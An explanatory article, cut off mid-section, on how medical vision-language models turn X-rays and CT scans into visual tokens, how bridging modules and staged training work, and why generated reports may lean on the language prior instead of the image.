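# How vision-language models read medical images, and how far their descriptions can be trusted

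## How a medical image is turned into visual tokens

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes images and text as input and writes text. Given a chest X-ray, a medical model can describe it in a few sentences, in the style of a radiologist's report, or answer a question about it. Developers have built such models for X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), microscope slides, skin photographs and pictures of the retina. Much of the interest comes from radiology, where a drafted report could save a doctor time.

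Radiology reports are repetitive, and many of them describe a heart of normal size and clear lungs. A model trained on many thousands of these reports can write a believable one from the request alone. What the model expects from text, before it uses the image, is called its language prior. It is hard to know how far to trust the finished report because it doesn't show which sentences came from the image and which from the prior.

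Every vision-language model has at least three parts, according to *The Revolution of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Caffagni, Cocchi and colleagues, 2024). A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors (ordered rows of numbers). A bridging module then converts those vectors into a form the language model can use, either one by one (a projector) or by condensing them into a smaller, fixed number of vectors (a resampler). The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, represent the image inside the language model, which writes the text.

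*MedM-VL* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical model as three functions. The encoder computes z = f(x) from the image x, the bridging module computes the visual tokens z′ = g(z), and the language model produces its answer from a single sequence containing z′ and the words of the request. The answer does not have to depend on z′. The language model learns during training how much weight to give the visual tokens, and it can learn to give them little weight if the words alone predict the answer well.

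### From film to patches

A frontal chest X-ray from a square detector 430 mm wide might have 3,000 pixels on each side. Most encoders accept only the image size they were trained on, so software first shrinks the image. One version of CLIP, a general encoder that OpenAI released in 2021 and that many medical models reused, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, which is about an eightieth of the original's pixels.

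The encoder then cuts this copy into squares. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the design, called the vision transformer, which treats the squares, or patches, the way a language model treats words. An image of H by W pixels in patches of P by P pixels gives N = HW/P² of them. With 336-pixel images and 14-pixel patches that makes 24 × 24 = 576. Each patch holds 14 × 14 pixels in three colour channels (for a grey film, three identical ones), hence 588 numbers. The encoder strings them into a vector xᵢ and computes

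zᵢ = E xᵢ + pᵢ

Here E is a matrix that the encoder learns in training and applies to every patch. In the "Large" variant, it turns each patch's 588 numbers into 1,024. The encoder also learns a vector pᵢ for each position i in the grid. Without pᵢ, the network would have no information about the order of the patches and could not distinguish a film from the same film with its patches shuffled. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the position vectors carry no information about rows and columns when training starts, so the encoder has to learn from examples which patches are next to each other.

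Up to this point each vector describes one patch and nothing else. Self-attention changes that. From every zᵢ the encoder computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ by multiplying it with three further learned matrices. The weight that patch i gives to patch j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the key. Patch i then adds the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, after one more learned transformation, to its own vector. (In practice several such calculations run side by side.) The Large variant has 24 layers of this, so a patch at the base of the left lung can take in the right base, the heart border and the edge of the film. This helps, since radiologists also compare the two sides. It also means that the vector at position i no longer describes position i alone, and a token's place in the grid is only a rough guide to where its information came from.

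The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open model family from Google DeepMind, has no image encoder. It multiplies raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels by a single matrix and passes the result to the language model, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The larger Gemma 4 models keep an encoder of 550 million parameters. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), a Gemma 4 model with an encoder outperformed the encoder-free model by 0.20 nats (a unit of information) when each used about 260 image tokens. The two models also differ in size and design, so the encoder may not account for the whole gap.

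### What the encoder learns from captions and reports

The matrices come from pretraining, which takes place before anyone attaches a language model. The usual method is contrastive. Developers collect images with their captions, and a second network turns each caption into a vector. For a batch of pairs, let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between the vector of image i and that of text j. CLIP's training lowers, for each image,

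−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

and the corresponding sum for each text, where τ is a learned number that sets how sharply the score punishes near misses. Each image has to pick its own caption out of the batch. SigLIP, a later encoder from Google, replaces the contest with a separate yes-or-no judgement on every pairing of image and text. The scale is large: CLIP learned from 400 million pairs, and the training of SigLIP 2 ran through 40 billion examples.

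Medical encoders learn the same way, from medical images paired with text. BiomedCLIP learned from 15 million images and captions in PubMed articles, of which only 222,000 contained X-rays. MedSigLIP, the encoder in Google's open MedGemma models, is SigLIP trained further on more than 33 million medical pairs. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), 32.6 million of these pairs use small patches of microscope slides, and 635,000 cover everything else, including chest X-rays. Google gave the medical data a weight of only 2 percent in the training mixture so that the encoder would keep its general abilities.

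*Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) explains why radiology reports make awkward captions. Many healthy films carry the same phrase, "No cardiopulmonary process", so contrastive training pulls them all towards one text and does not reward the encoder for keeping the differences between patients. Nor does it reward keeping details that the radiologist left out. The similarity score also uses one summary vector for the whole image, whereas the language model later receives the vectors of the separate patches, which the training never checked against anything.

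Pérez-García and colleagues trained their alternative, RAD-DINO, on 838,000 chest X-rays with no text. In one training task, the encoder predicts the features of hidden patches. In another, it learns to give matching features to a small crop and a larger view of the same X-ray. They then attached each of several frozen encoders, whose weights stay fixed, to the same language model, Vicuna-7B. They trained the language model to write reports and scored how well these agreed with the radiologists on 14 findings. RAD-DINO scored 31.9 out of 100, CLIP at 336 pixels 25.3 and BiomedCLIP 24.9.

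Part of RAD-DINO's lead over BiomedCLIP could come from higher image resolution, since RAD-DINO takes images 518 pixels wide and BiomedCLIP takes 224. The fairest comparison is with BioViL-T, which learned from images and reports at 512 pixels. A version of RAD-DINO trained on only the same X-rays scored 31.5 against BioViL-T's 28.4, though the two differ in architecture and number of tokens. The weakness of contrastive patch vectors is clearer when the task is to outline chest tubes. With a minimal decoder, RAD-DINO's patch vectors gave an overlap score of 63 and BiomedCLIP's gave 33.

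As of September 2026, medical models typically still used frozen encoders with contrastive pretraining, according to *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (2026). A frozen encoder limits the whole model, because later components cannot recover from the visual tokens what the encoder discarded. Shi and colleagues found that a general encoder such as SigLIP did better when they kept training it along with the rest of the model.

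### How small a finding can be

At 336 pixels, one pixel of the example film covers 430/336 = 1.28 mm, and one 14-pixel patch is about 18 mm wide. A lung nodule 6 mm across is 4.7 pixels wide and, if it falls inside a single patch, fills about 9 percent of the patch's area. *Seeing What Matters* (2026) gives 256 pixels as typical of the heavily shrunken inputs in most report-writing systems. At that size, the same nodule is 3.6 pixels wide.

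MedGemma takes images of 896 by 896 pixels, according to its technical report. At this resolution, the nodule is 12.5 pixels wide and a patch covers 6.7 mm, so the nodule can fill most of a patch. The grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. In Gemma 3, the model MedGemma is built on, the software then averages the vectors in blocks of 4 by 4, which leaves 16 × 16 = 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) gives the same number of tokens for MedGemma.

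Each of these tokens covers about 27 mm of the film, more than a patch did at 336 pixels, but the encoder computed it from pixels less than half a millimetre wide, so it can still carry fine detail. However, averaging the 16 vectors reduces a change the nodule made in only one of them to a sixteenth of its strength, unless self-attention has already spread that change to the neighbouring vectors. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that a fixed input size can make small objects disappear, and offers an optional remedy that cuts an image into crops and encodes each at 896 pixels. With four crops of the example film, the nodule would be 25 pixels wide.

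Current commercial services shrink images far less. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out the resizing rules for seven models in November 2026. The last three rows below show the results of applying those rules to the same square film.

| Model | Width received | 6 mm nodule | Tokens or patches | Film width per token or patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, an open general model of 2023 with CLIP | 336 pixels | 4.7 pixels | 576 | 18 mm |
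| MedGemma 4B (July 2025) and 1.5 4B (April 2026) | 896 pixels | 12.5 pixels | 256 | 27 mm |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default setting | roughly 2,000 to 2,300 pixels (estimate) | 28 to 32 pixels | at most 1,120 | 13 mm |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | about 1,930 pixels | 27 pixels | about 4,760 | 6 mm |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default setting | 3,000 pixels | 42 pixels | about 8,840 | 5 mm |

Vohra and Xu tested how many pixels the models need to read printed codes. On small canvases, every model read at least half of the codes at a letter height of 6 pixels or less. But those letters were black on a white label with a red ring around it. A nodule is a faint shadow that may lie behind a rib, so a model probably has little chance of seeing one at 4.7 pixels.

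When small details in ordinary photographs were lost, Claude and Gemini said about half the time that they could not tell. Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43 to 48 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 9 percent for Claude. These rates can't be assumed to apply to X-rays, but they show that a model can make a confident claim about a detail it has lost.

Resolution also matters less for some findings than this arithmetic suggests. Google compared MedSigLIP at 448 pixels with its own older chest X-ray encoder at 1,280 on 13 findings, measuring the chance that each encoder ranks a film with the finding above one without it. MedSigLIP averaged 0.844 and the older encoder 0.824, so better pretraining can evidently outweigh a threefold loss of width. An enlarged heart remains easy to see in a smaller image. More surprisingly, MedSigLIP also did better on fractures, with 0.708 against 0.637,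 although neither score is good.

Image resolution does matter for small targets. In *Impact of Input Resolution in Mammographic Mass Detection* (2026), a study of detectors that produce no text, larger input images improved detection most for the smallest breast masses, but these masses still had the lowest scores at every input size. On one mammogram with two small masses side by side, one of nine detectors found both at 512 by 416 pixels, and seven did at 1,600 by 1,280.

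### CT volumes

A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, often several hundred. Encoding one also requires a way to input the volume and a way to represent the full range of densities. Shi and colleagues describe two ways to handle the volume. A 3D encoder takes the whole block and cuts it into small cubes. A 2D encoder processes each slice as a separate picture, which produces a very long list of vectors that the model then has to shorten.

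MedGemma 1.5 processes a scan slice by slice. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) sets a limit of 85 slices, each resized to 896 by 896 pixels and turned into 256 visual tokens, for a total of at most 21,760. If a study has more slices, the software picks 85 that are evenly spaced. From 340 slices of 1 mm, it would keep every fourth, and a nodule less than 3 mm across could lie entirely within the skipped slices.

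The other difficulty is representing density. CT measures it in Hounsfield units, on which air is −1,000 and water is 0, but MedGemma's encoder accepts only 256 levels of brightness per colour channel. Google therefore assigns a different density range to each of the three channels. Red covers −1,024 to 1,024, from air to dense bone, in steps of 8 units. Green covers the soft tissues, from −135 to 215. Blue covers 0 to 80 in steps of about 0.3, fine enough to distinguish grey from white matter in the brain or to show fresh bleeding. MRI has no absolute scale, so the software rescales each volume from its darkest to its brightest value and copies the result into all three channels.

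Systems differ widely in how much of a scan they pass on. In *Resolution Meets Reduction*, Suprijadi, Stock and colleagues (2026) compared set-ups whose encoders produced from 640 to 65,536 vectors per scan. They also tried cropping each scan to the relevant part of the body, so that the same number of tokens covered less tissue in finer detail. Cropping raised the score for clinical findings in 19 of 20 settings, by an average of 3.7 points with a 3D encoder and 1.1 with a slice-based one.

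Shi and colleagues found that a general 2D encoder beat a 3D encoder trained on CT at report writing (0.441 against 0.419), even though they averaged the 2D encoder's vectors over all slices. Averaging removes the information about which slice a finding came from, so the result suggests that their test rewarded naming a finding far more than locating it.

### Three meanings of "grounded"

Papers often describe a model's text as "grounded" in the image, but they use the word in different ways. *Learning from Medical Entity Trees* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for captions that state only what the picture shows, and uses "image dependency" to mean that the answer can't be guessed from the question alone. In other papers, "visual grounding" means drawing a box around an object. Three terms distinguish these meanings. Image dependence is how much the output changes when the image changes.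 Factual match is agreement between the text and what the image shows. Localization is marking where a stated finding lies in the image.

If a model writes "no pneumothorax" (no air around the lung) under every film, most of its sentences will be true, because most films show none. But what it writes doesn't depend on the image at all.

Suppose a model confuses left and right, so that it reports fluid on the left whenever the fluid is on the right, and vice versa. These sentences follow the image closely, but they are all false because they name the wrong side.

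A model can also draw a box in the right place when its text is wrong and its output doesn't depend on the image. Suppose a model answers every film with "mildly enlarged heart" and draws the same box low in the middle of the chest. If a patient's heart is massively enlarged, the text gives the wrong degree, but the box is still correct because hearts sit in much the same place. Conversely, a model may describe a nodule correctly, change its answer when the film changes, and still put the box on the wrong rib.

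Each property needs its own measurement. An accuracy score measures whether an answer matches the facts, but not whether it depends on the image. To test that, a researcher has to change the image and see whether the answer changes. Localization is usually measured by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the model's box and an expert's box divided by the total area the two cover. Two equal boxes, one shifted sideways by half its width, score 33 percent. On chest X-rays, MedGemma 4B averaged 3 percent, its successor MedGemma 1.5 4B, which had been trained on such boxes, averaged 38 percent, and Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 39 percent.

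### Datasets

Five public collections supply many of the images and questions in this research.

- MIMIC-CXR holds about 377,000 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital with some 227,000 free-text reports.
- VQA-RAD consists of questions and answers that clinicians wrote about radiology images.
- SLAKE is a similar expert-made set for radiology, in English and Chinese.
- PathVQA asks about pathology images, mostly tissue under the microscope.
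- PMC-VQA is a much larger set of questions about figures from the open medical articles in PubMed Central.

Many models have been trained on this material. MedGemma used the training portions of MIMIC-CXR, SLAKE and VQA-RAD, and its developers dropped PathVQA because they doubted the quality of its data. They also found that the original split of VQA-RAD puts some of the same images in both the training and test sets, with different questions, so they used another split. A model's score on the original split can partly reflect training on the same images.

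## How the bridging module passes the image to the language model

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one. In Vicuna-7B, the language model inside several early medical systems, this vector has 4,096 numbers, while CLIP's Large encoder produces 1,024 numbers per image patch. The numbers also represent different things, because the two networks learned separately. The bridging module therefore has to change both the length of each patch vector and what its numbers represent.

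Most designs put the converted vectors and the request in a single sequence, usually with the vectors first. The language model runs self-attention over this sequence much as the encoder does over patches, except that each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Every word of the answer can therefore draw on the visual tokens, with weights that the language model recomputes for each word. A visual token only has to make the right words more probable, even if it doesn't match any word in the vocabulary.

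In their 2024 overview, Caffagni and colleagues listed 35 general models with their bridging modules. Seventeen used a projector, eight added new layers inside the language model, and seven condensed the vectors with learned queries. The other three mixed these methods or used convolutions, which combine neighbouring vectors.

### Converting each vector separately

The simplest projector multiplies every encoder vector by the same matrix:

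hᵢ = W zᵢ + b

Here zᵢ is the encoder's final vector for patch i, and hᵢ is the visual token. The matrix W turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096, so it has 4,096 × 1,024 = 4,194,304 entries, and the bias b adds another 4,096. *Honeybee* (Cha, Kang and colleagues, 2023) also reports about 4 million parameters for its linear projector. LLaVA, an open general-purpose model from 2023, uses a layer of this kind, and *LLaVA-Med* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2023) kept it when adapting LLaVA to medical images.

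LLaVA-1.5, released later the same year, uses two layers:

hᵢ = W₂ GELU(W₁ zᵢ + b₁) + b₂

GELU is a fixed function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Without it, W₂ and W₁ would multiply out to a single matrix, and the second layer would add nothing. W₁ is the same size as W above, and W₂ has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 16.8 million. Together they have about 21 million entries, equal to 0.3 percent of the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter language model.

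A projector processes each patch separately, so the encoder or the language model has to do any comparison between the left and right lungs. The projector keeps one token for every patch, in the original order. A single linear layer can also preserve all the information in each patch's vector, because zᵢ can be calculated exactly from hᵢ if the 1,024 columns of W are linearly independent. If a model with such a layer misses a nodule that left a trace in the encoder's vectors, the trace probably reached the language model, which didn't make enough use of it.

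XrayGPT, a chest X-ray model that first appeared in 2023, also has a linear bridge. Thawakar, Shaker and colleagues (2024), in *XrayGPT*, take features from MedCLIP, a medical encoder, reduce them to 512 numbers, and train one linear layer to convert the result for a medical version of Vicuna. They call these "image-level features", which suggests a summary of the whole film instead of a vector for each patch. If so, the same 512 numbers have to encode a small finding along with the heart, the ribs and everything else. The review *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) describes the bridge the same way. XrayGPT is based on the general model MiniGPT-4, which has learned queries in front of its linear layer, so the two models' bridges are easy to confuse.

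Some newer projectors contain several small networks, known as experts, and a router that decides how much each one contributes:

hᵢ = Σₖ gₖ Eₖ(zᵢ)

Eₖ is the k-th expert and gₖ is its weight. *Connector-S* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical example, Uni-Med, whose router computes the weights from the visual token and a token for the task. The same patch can therefore produce different visual tokens for report writing and question answering.

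### Condensing the vectors with learned queries

With a projector, the sequence gets longer as the image gets larger. The language model does most of the computing, so processing the longer sequence requires far more computation than the bridge itself. In Cha and colleagues' tests, a training step took 3.04 seconds with the 4-million-parameter linear layer and 256 visual tokens, but only 2.28 seconds with a 105-million-parameter resampler and 144 tokens.

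A resampler contains M learned vectors, called queries. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay the same for every image. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Resampler*, write the standard calculation as

K = X W_K,  V = X W_V,  Y = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The N rows of X are the encoder's vectors, the M rows of Q are the queries, and d is the length of a query. The product QKᵀ contains a score for each pair of query and patch. Softmax turns each query's scores into weights that add up to 1, and each row of Y is the resulting weighted average. The output always has M tokens, whether the encoder produced 500 vectors or 5,000.

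Suppose a small nodule has changed only one of 576 patch vectors. If a query gives every patch the same score, the nodule's patch gets a weight of 1/576, or 0.17 percent, and contributes almost nothing to the average. If its score is 3 higher than the others, the weight rises to 3.4 percent. Its score must be about 6.4 higher for this one patch to make up half of the token. Training can produce differences of that size, but only for features that help to predict the training texts.

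The best-known module of this type is the Q-Former. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *BLIP-2*, built it from a small language model, BERT, and added attention to the image in every other block. It has 188 million parameters and 32 queries of 768 numbers each. Every block also has self-attention, through which the queries exchange information with one another and, in some training tasks, with the caption. The Q-Former reduces an encoder output of 257 vectors with 1,024 numbers each to 32 vectors with 768 each, less than a tenth as many numbers. A linear layer then expands each of the 32 vectors to the length of the language model's input vectors. According to the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), 32 and 64 are typical numbers of queries.

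Li and colleagues at Salesforce regard this narrow passage as an advantage because it removes irrelevant visual information before it reaches the language model. Their module learned what was relevant from the captions of 129 million images, mostly from the web. A radiologist may care about something in the corner of the film that such captions would never mention. Cha and colleagues show a photograph of a man at a table on which a resampler's weights are concentrated on the man, with little weight on the meals, the cups and the people behind him. The next section describes experiments that swap one module for another to measure how much this reduces accuracy.

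MedGemma shortens the sequence by averaging blocks of 16 vectors, without learned queries. Its bridge comes from Gemma 3, whose published code then uses a single matrix to map each average to the width of the language model. Each token still corresponds to a fixed square of the film. A nodule in one patch always has a weight of one sixteenth (6.25 percent) in its token, whereas in a resampler its weight can fall to 0.17 percent or reach 50 percent.

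### Adding the image between the layers of the language model

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, left the visual tokens out of the text sequence. They took a finished language model, froze it, and put new layers between the existing ones. In simplified form, each new layer computes

x′ = x + tanh(a) · CrossAttn(x, z)

where x is the vector of a text token at that depth and z stands for the visual tokens. CrossAttn is attention in which the queries come from the text and the keys and values from the image. The number a is a gate, one for each new layer, and it starts at zero. (A second gated step, an ordinary feed-forward network, follows.) Since tanh(0) = 0, x′ equals x at the start, and the model writes exactly what the language model would have written without an image. Its image dependence is zero until training opens the gates.

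A gate can open because the slope of tanh is 1 at a = 0, so training can change a as soon as the output of CrossAttn, which is still random, happens to help or hurt the prediction. The weights inside CrossAttn cannot learn yet, because their training signal is multiplied by tanh(a), which is zero. They begin to learn once a has moved. In a version with 24 language-model layers, Alayrac and colleagues found that all the gates grew quickly and that those in deeper layers tended to grow more. They warn against reading much into this, because the signals that the gates multiply may also differ in size from layer to layer. A large gate is therefore poor evidence that the text depends on the image.

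Flamingo also uses a resampler, which condenses each image or video to 64 tokens that the new layers attend to. Each word attends directly only to the last image before it, and information from earlier images can arrive only through the text in between. This would matter if a user supplied last year's X-ray, then today's, and asked what had changed, because the words of the question would attend directly only to today's X-ray.

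Med-Flamingo applies this design to medicine. Its developers took OpenFlamingo, an open copy of Flamingo, and continued training it on medical literature, using both single images with captions and running text with images in it, according to *Med-Flamingo*. They trained 1.3 billion of the model's 8.3 billion parameters, in the resampler and the gated layers. LLaVA-Med's linear bridge has about 300 times fewer parameters than that. The training took almost seven days (*Med-Flamingo* gives 2,700 steps).

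Training on running text with images prepares a model for requests that contain a few solved examples before the actual question. LLaVA-Med had no such training data. *MMed-RAG* (2024) reports that when researchers added solved examples to the requests for version 1.5, its accuracy on questions about chest X-rays fell from 75.5 to 66.8 percent. The researchers attribute the drop to the missing training data, which is plausible, but they did not retrain the model to check.

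### What replaced the models of 2023

LLaVA-Med, XrayGPT and Med-Flamingo are now mainly of historical interest, although many of the studies in later sections tested one of them. Their successors changed the encoder, the resolution and the language model more than the basic design of the bridging module. An early example is Llama3-Med (June 2024), described in *Advancing High Resolution Vision-Language Models in Biomedicine* (Chen, Pekis and Brown, 2024). It enlarges each image to 756 and 1,134 pixels, cuts the copies into pieces that fit a 378-pixel encoder, and passes the joined features through one bridging module. Google released MedGemma in May 2025 and MedGemma 1.5 in January 2026, and published a technical report a few months after each.

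Outside medicine, Li and colleagues at Li Auto still described the usual design in June 2026 as a frozen encoder and language model with a trained bridge between them. Alternatively, the language model can learn from images and text together from the start. An early example was Kosmos-1, a general model from 2023. According to Caffagni and colleagues, its developers trained a language model of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch with a frozen encoder attached. Google has described its Gemini models as jointly trained since the first version. In the Gemma 4 model without an encoder, only the matrix that multiplies the raw patches takes the place of the encoder and bridge.

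Joint training introduces images before the language model has been fully trained on text alone. It doesn't remove the language prior, however, because the model still learns to predict words, and each word is still largely predictable from the words before it.

Even the type of bridge is mostly unknown for the large commercial models. Thawakar and colleagues made this point about GPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish image size limits and the number of tokens an image uses, but little about the component that produces the tokens. Outside researchers can change the inputs to these models and compare the outputs, but they need an open model such as MedGemma to measure what happens to the visual tokens inside.

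### Training in stages

Most developers of medical models start from an encoder and a language model that already work. They freeze some parts and train others, which saves computing time and protects abilities that training on a narrow set of images could erase. The table shows how developers applied this approach to four of the models above.

| Model and stage | Parts in training | Frozen parts | Material |
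|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, stage 1 | linear layer | encoder, language model | 600,000 captioned figures from medical articles |
| LLaVA-Med, stage 2 | linear layer, language model | encoder | conversations about 60,000 images |
| XrayGPT, stages 1 and 2 | linear layer | encoder, language model | 213,514 pairs of X-ray and summary from MIMIC-CXR, then about 3,000 from another collection |
| BLIP-2, stage 1 | Q-Former | encoder (no large language model attached yet) | 129 million images with captions |
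| BLIP-2, stage 2 | Q-Former, linear layer | encoder, language model | the same images |
| Med-Flamingo | resampler, gated layers | encoder, language model | medical literature with images |

In the first stage of training, LLaVA-Med was given figures with requests to describe them, and the original captions were the target outputs. Only the matrix could change, so training had to adjust it to produce visual tokens that would lead the unchanged language model to generate the captions. Chen, Pekis and Brown found that adding more data at this stage helped little, because the small trainable part soon reaches its limit when the rest of the model is frozen.

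The second stage taught LLaVA-Med to hold a conversation. The two stages together took 15 hours on eight graphics processors. Li and colleagues at Microsoft compared the model after each stage on 193 new questions, with GPT-4 grading the answers relative to its own. LLaVA-Med scored 23.3 percent after the first stage, below the general LLaVA's 36.1 percent, and 50.2 percent after the second. GPT-4 worked from captions and text and never received the images, so the scores measure how well the answers agree with the captions and how helpful their style is, but not whether the answers depend on the image.

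Freezing the language model prevents training from adding new expectations to its language prior, but the existing ones remain. XrayGPT's developers froze Vicuna only after tuning it on 100,000 conversations between patients and doctors and 20,000 about radiology, all without images. LLaVA-Med's second training stage changes the language model, so its medical expectations form while the images are present. Either way, the model learns what medical text usually contains.

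MedGemma's training had more stages. Google first trained the encoder further on medical images, then continued training the whole model on a mixture that included medical images, and later added reinforcement learning.

### What the next-word loss rewards

All of these models learn to write by predicting the next word. For a training report with words w₁ to w_L, a request q and visual tokens h, the loss is

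−Σₗ log p(wₗ | h, q, w₁, …, wₗ₋₁)

The model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the loss is small when it gave the actual next word a high probability. The loss formula includes the visual tokens, but anything that helps predict the words will lower the loss, whether or not it comes from the image.

Take a collection in which 90 percent of the reports say "no effusion" (no fluid around the lung) and 10 percent report an effusion, and look only at this choice. A model that gives each possibility a probability of one half has an average loss of ln 2 = 0.693. Now let the model learn the proportions and give "no effusion" a probability of 0.9 for every patient. Its average loss is

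−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325

The loss has fallen by more than half without the model using any images. If the model always writes the more probable phrase, its sentence is correct for 90 percent of patients, but it misses every effusion.

A second model uses the images and gives the correct phrase a probability of 0.95 each time, so its average loss is −ln 0.95 = 0.051. Training therefore does push the model to use the image, but doing so lowers the loss by only 0.274 for one decision, or less than 0.005 per word in a 60-word report. Most of the other words are stock phrases, which the model can learn faster and more easily than the look of fluid at the base of a lung. The loss also weights all words equally, so a wrong "no" before "effusion" adds no more to it than an equally improbable word where a mistake would be harmless.

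A model that uses the image correctly may still write the same sentence for every patient. Suppose the odds of an effusion are 1 to 9 before the model sees the film, and the film shows a faint shadow that is three times as common in patients with an effusion as in patients without one. The shadow raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent, so the most probable phrase is still "no effusion". The text would change only if the finding were more than nine times as common in patients with an effusion. An image-swap test that compares only the written reports would therefore miss the image's effect on the model's probabilities.

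The model also predicts each word from the earlier words of the report. During training, those words come from the radiologist. If the radiologist has already mentioned an enlarged heart and congested vessels, an effusion is more likely, and the model can learn this from the text. In use, the model writes the earlier words itself, so one invented finding near the beginning can make others more likely further down.

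The bridging module can also lower the loss without using the image. A linear layer adds the same vector b to every visual token, whatever the film shows. Caffagni and colleagues describe prompt tuning, which adapts a language model by training only a few vectors that are placed in front of every text input. The vector b could work in a similar way and make the language model more likely to write caption-like text. A falling loss in the first stage therefore doesn't prove that visual information is reaching the language model.

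The choice of training text can make the problem better or worse. For LLaVA-Med's second stage, GPT-4 wrote questions and answers about each image from its caption and from sentences in the article, without access to the image. In one conversation about a CT scan with a lung cavity, the assistant is asked to explain the cavity, lists possible causes such as tuberculosis and cancer, and recommends a biopsy. Hardly any of that answer depends on the scan, so training on it mostly teaches a model to recall medical knowledge. Thawakar and colleagues, by contrast, removed sentences that compare a film with the patient's earlier ones. A single film can't show change over time, so a model trained on those sentences would learn to make up comparisons.

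Their results also show how much training on text alone can raise a score. They measured ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words between the model's summary and the reference, while changing MiniGPT-4 into XrayGPT step by step. MiniGPT-4 scored 0.131, and adding a medical encoder raised the score to 0.152. Tuning the language model on medical conversations raised it to 0.210, and adding radiology conversations raised it to 0.321. Nearly nine tenths of the improvement came from training the language model on text. The encoder's share might have been different if it had been added last, and a better language model may also make better use of the same visual tokens. Still, ROUGE-1 mostly measures how closely the model's wording matches a radiologist's, and the model learned that wording from the text.

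Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers has the same weakness, since a lucky guess from the language prior earns the full reward. The first stage of BLIP-2 includes tasks without this weakness. In one, the Q-Former has to decide whether a caption belongs to an image or to a different one. The caption alone helps little, so the loss can hardly fall unless the queries extract information from the image. But this task trains only the Q-Former. When the language model is added in the second stage, the next-word loss is the only loss.

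## Experiments that change the bridging module or the visual tokens

Researchers can measure what the bridging module and the visual tokens contribute by changing them and keeping the rest of the model fixed. They can train several models that differ only in the bridging module and compare their scores to see which design helps a model learn its task. They can also take a trained model and delete, average or replace its visual tokens before it writes. This second method reveals more about how much the text depends on the image, because the request and the trained weights stay the same.

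### Comparisons on general images

Cha and colleagues compared three modules in late 2023 on six tasks about position, such as locating an object or saying how two objects relate. With 256 visual tokens each, a linear projector averaged 52.6 out of 100 and a resampler 45.6. Their own module, which combines neighbouring vectors by convolution, averaged 56.3, and 53.5 with only 144 tokens. The projector and the convolutional module keep the tokens in the order of the image. A resampler's tokens don't correspond to fixed places in the image, so the language model has to infer where their content came from.

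A few months later, *MM1* (McKinzie, Gan and colleagues, 2024) reached a different conclusion. It compared averaging, convolution and learned queries, using 64 or 144 tokens and images 224 or 336 pixels wide. Scores rose with more tokens and larger images, but no type of module was consistently ahead. (*VILA* (2023) reports that resolution matters more than the number of tokens.) The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement over modules. Three of *MM1*'s eight benchmarks ask for captions, which mostly name the main things in a picture, so a resampler that concentrates on those loses little. The comparison also left out projectors, which keep every token.

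*To Preserve or To Compress* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) followed the LLaVA-1.5 recipe with a different language model and compared the two-layer projector, which keeps every token, with modules that condense the image to 144 tokens. Lin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of keeping every token shrinks as resolution rises. Their scores support this for questions about the whole picture, such as its style or setting, but the pattern is uneven for questions about details. On those, the projector led simple averaging by 0.4 points at 224 pixels, 7.1 at 336 and 1.3 at 448, and its lead over the Q-Former grew from 11.1 points to 13.3.

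The most recent of these comparisons, *LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, May 2026), tested a resampler against a module that joins the vectors of neighbouring patches end to end and converts each block into one token. This module keeps the spatial order, as a projector does, but reduces the number of tokens. It scored higher than the resampler in all five settings. With a quarter of the tokens left and 8 million training examples, it averaged 71.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 64.8 for the resampler. With a sixteenth of the tokens left and 16 million examples, its lead was only 0.4 points.

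Resamplers may do badly partly because of a problem in training. With 8 million examples, Fang and colleagues' resampler scored 67.7 when it kept a sixteenth of the tokens and 64.8 when it kept a quarter. Keeping more tokens leaves more room for detail, so the lower score suggests that the resampler wasn't trained well. Lin and colleagues also found the Q-Former slow to learn, but they trained on only 1.23 million examples, whereas InstructBLIP, a general model with a Q-Former, was trained on about 130 million. These comparisons therefore measure how easily a module learns from a given amount of data as well as how much detail it can pass on.

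### Comparisons on CT scans

Medical collections are small by these standards. CT-RATE, a public set of chest scans, and Merlin, a set of abdominal scans, each hold about 25,000 studies with reports.

Researchers usually score the generated reports by their findings. A program reads the model's report and the radiologist's, and notes which findings on a fixed list each one states. Precision P is the share of the model's findings that the radiologist also reported. Recall R is the share of the radiologist's findings that the model reported. The F1 score combines them:

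F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A macro F1 score is the average over all findings on the list, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one.

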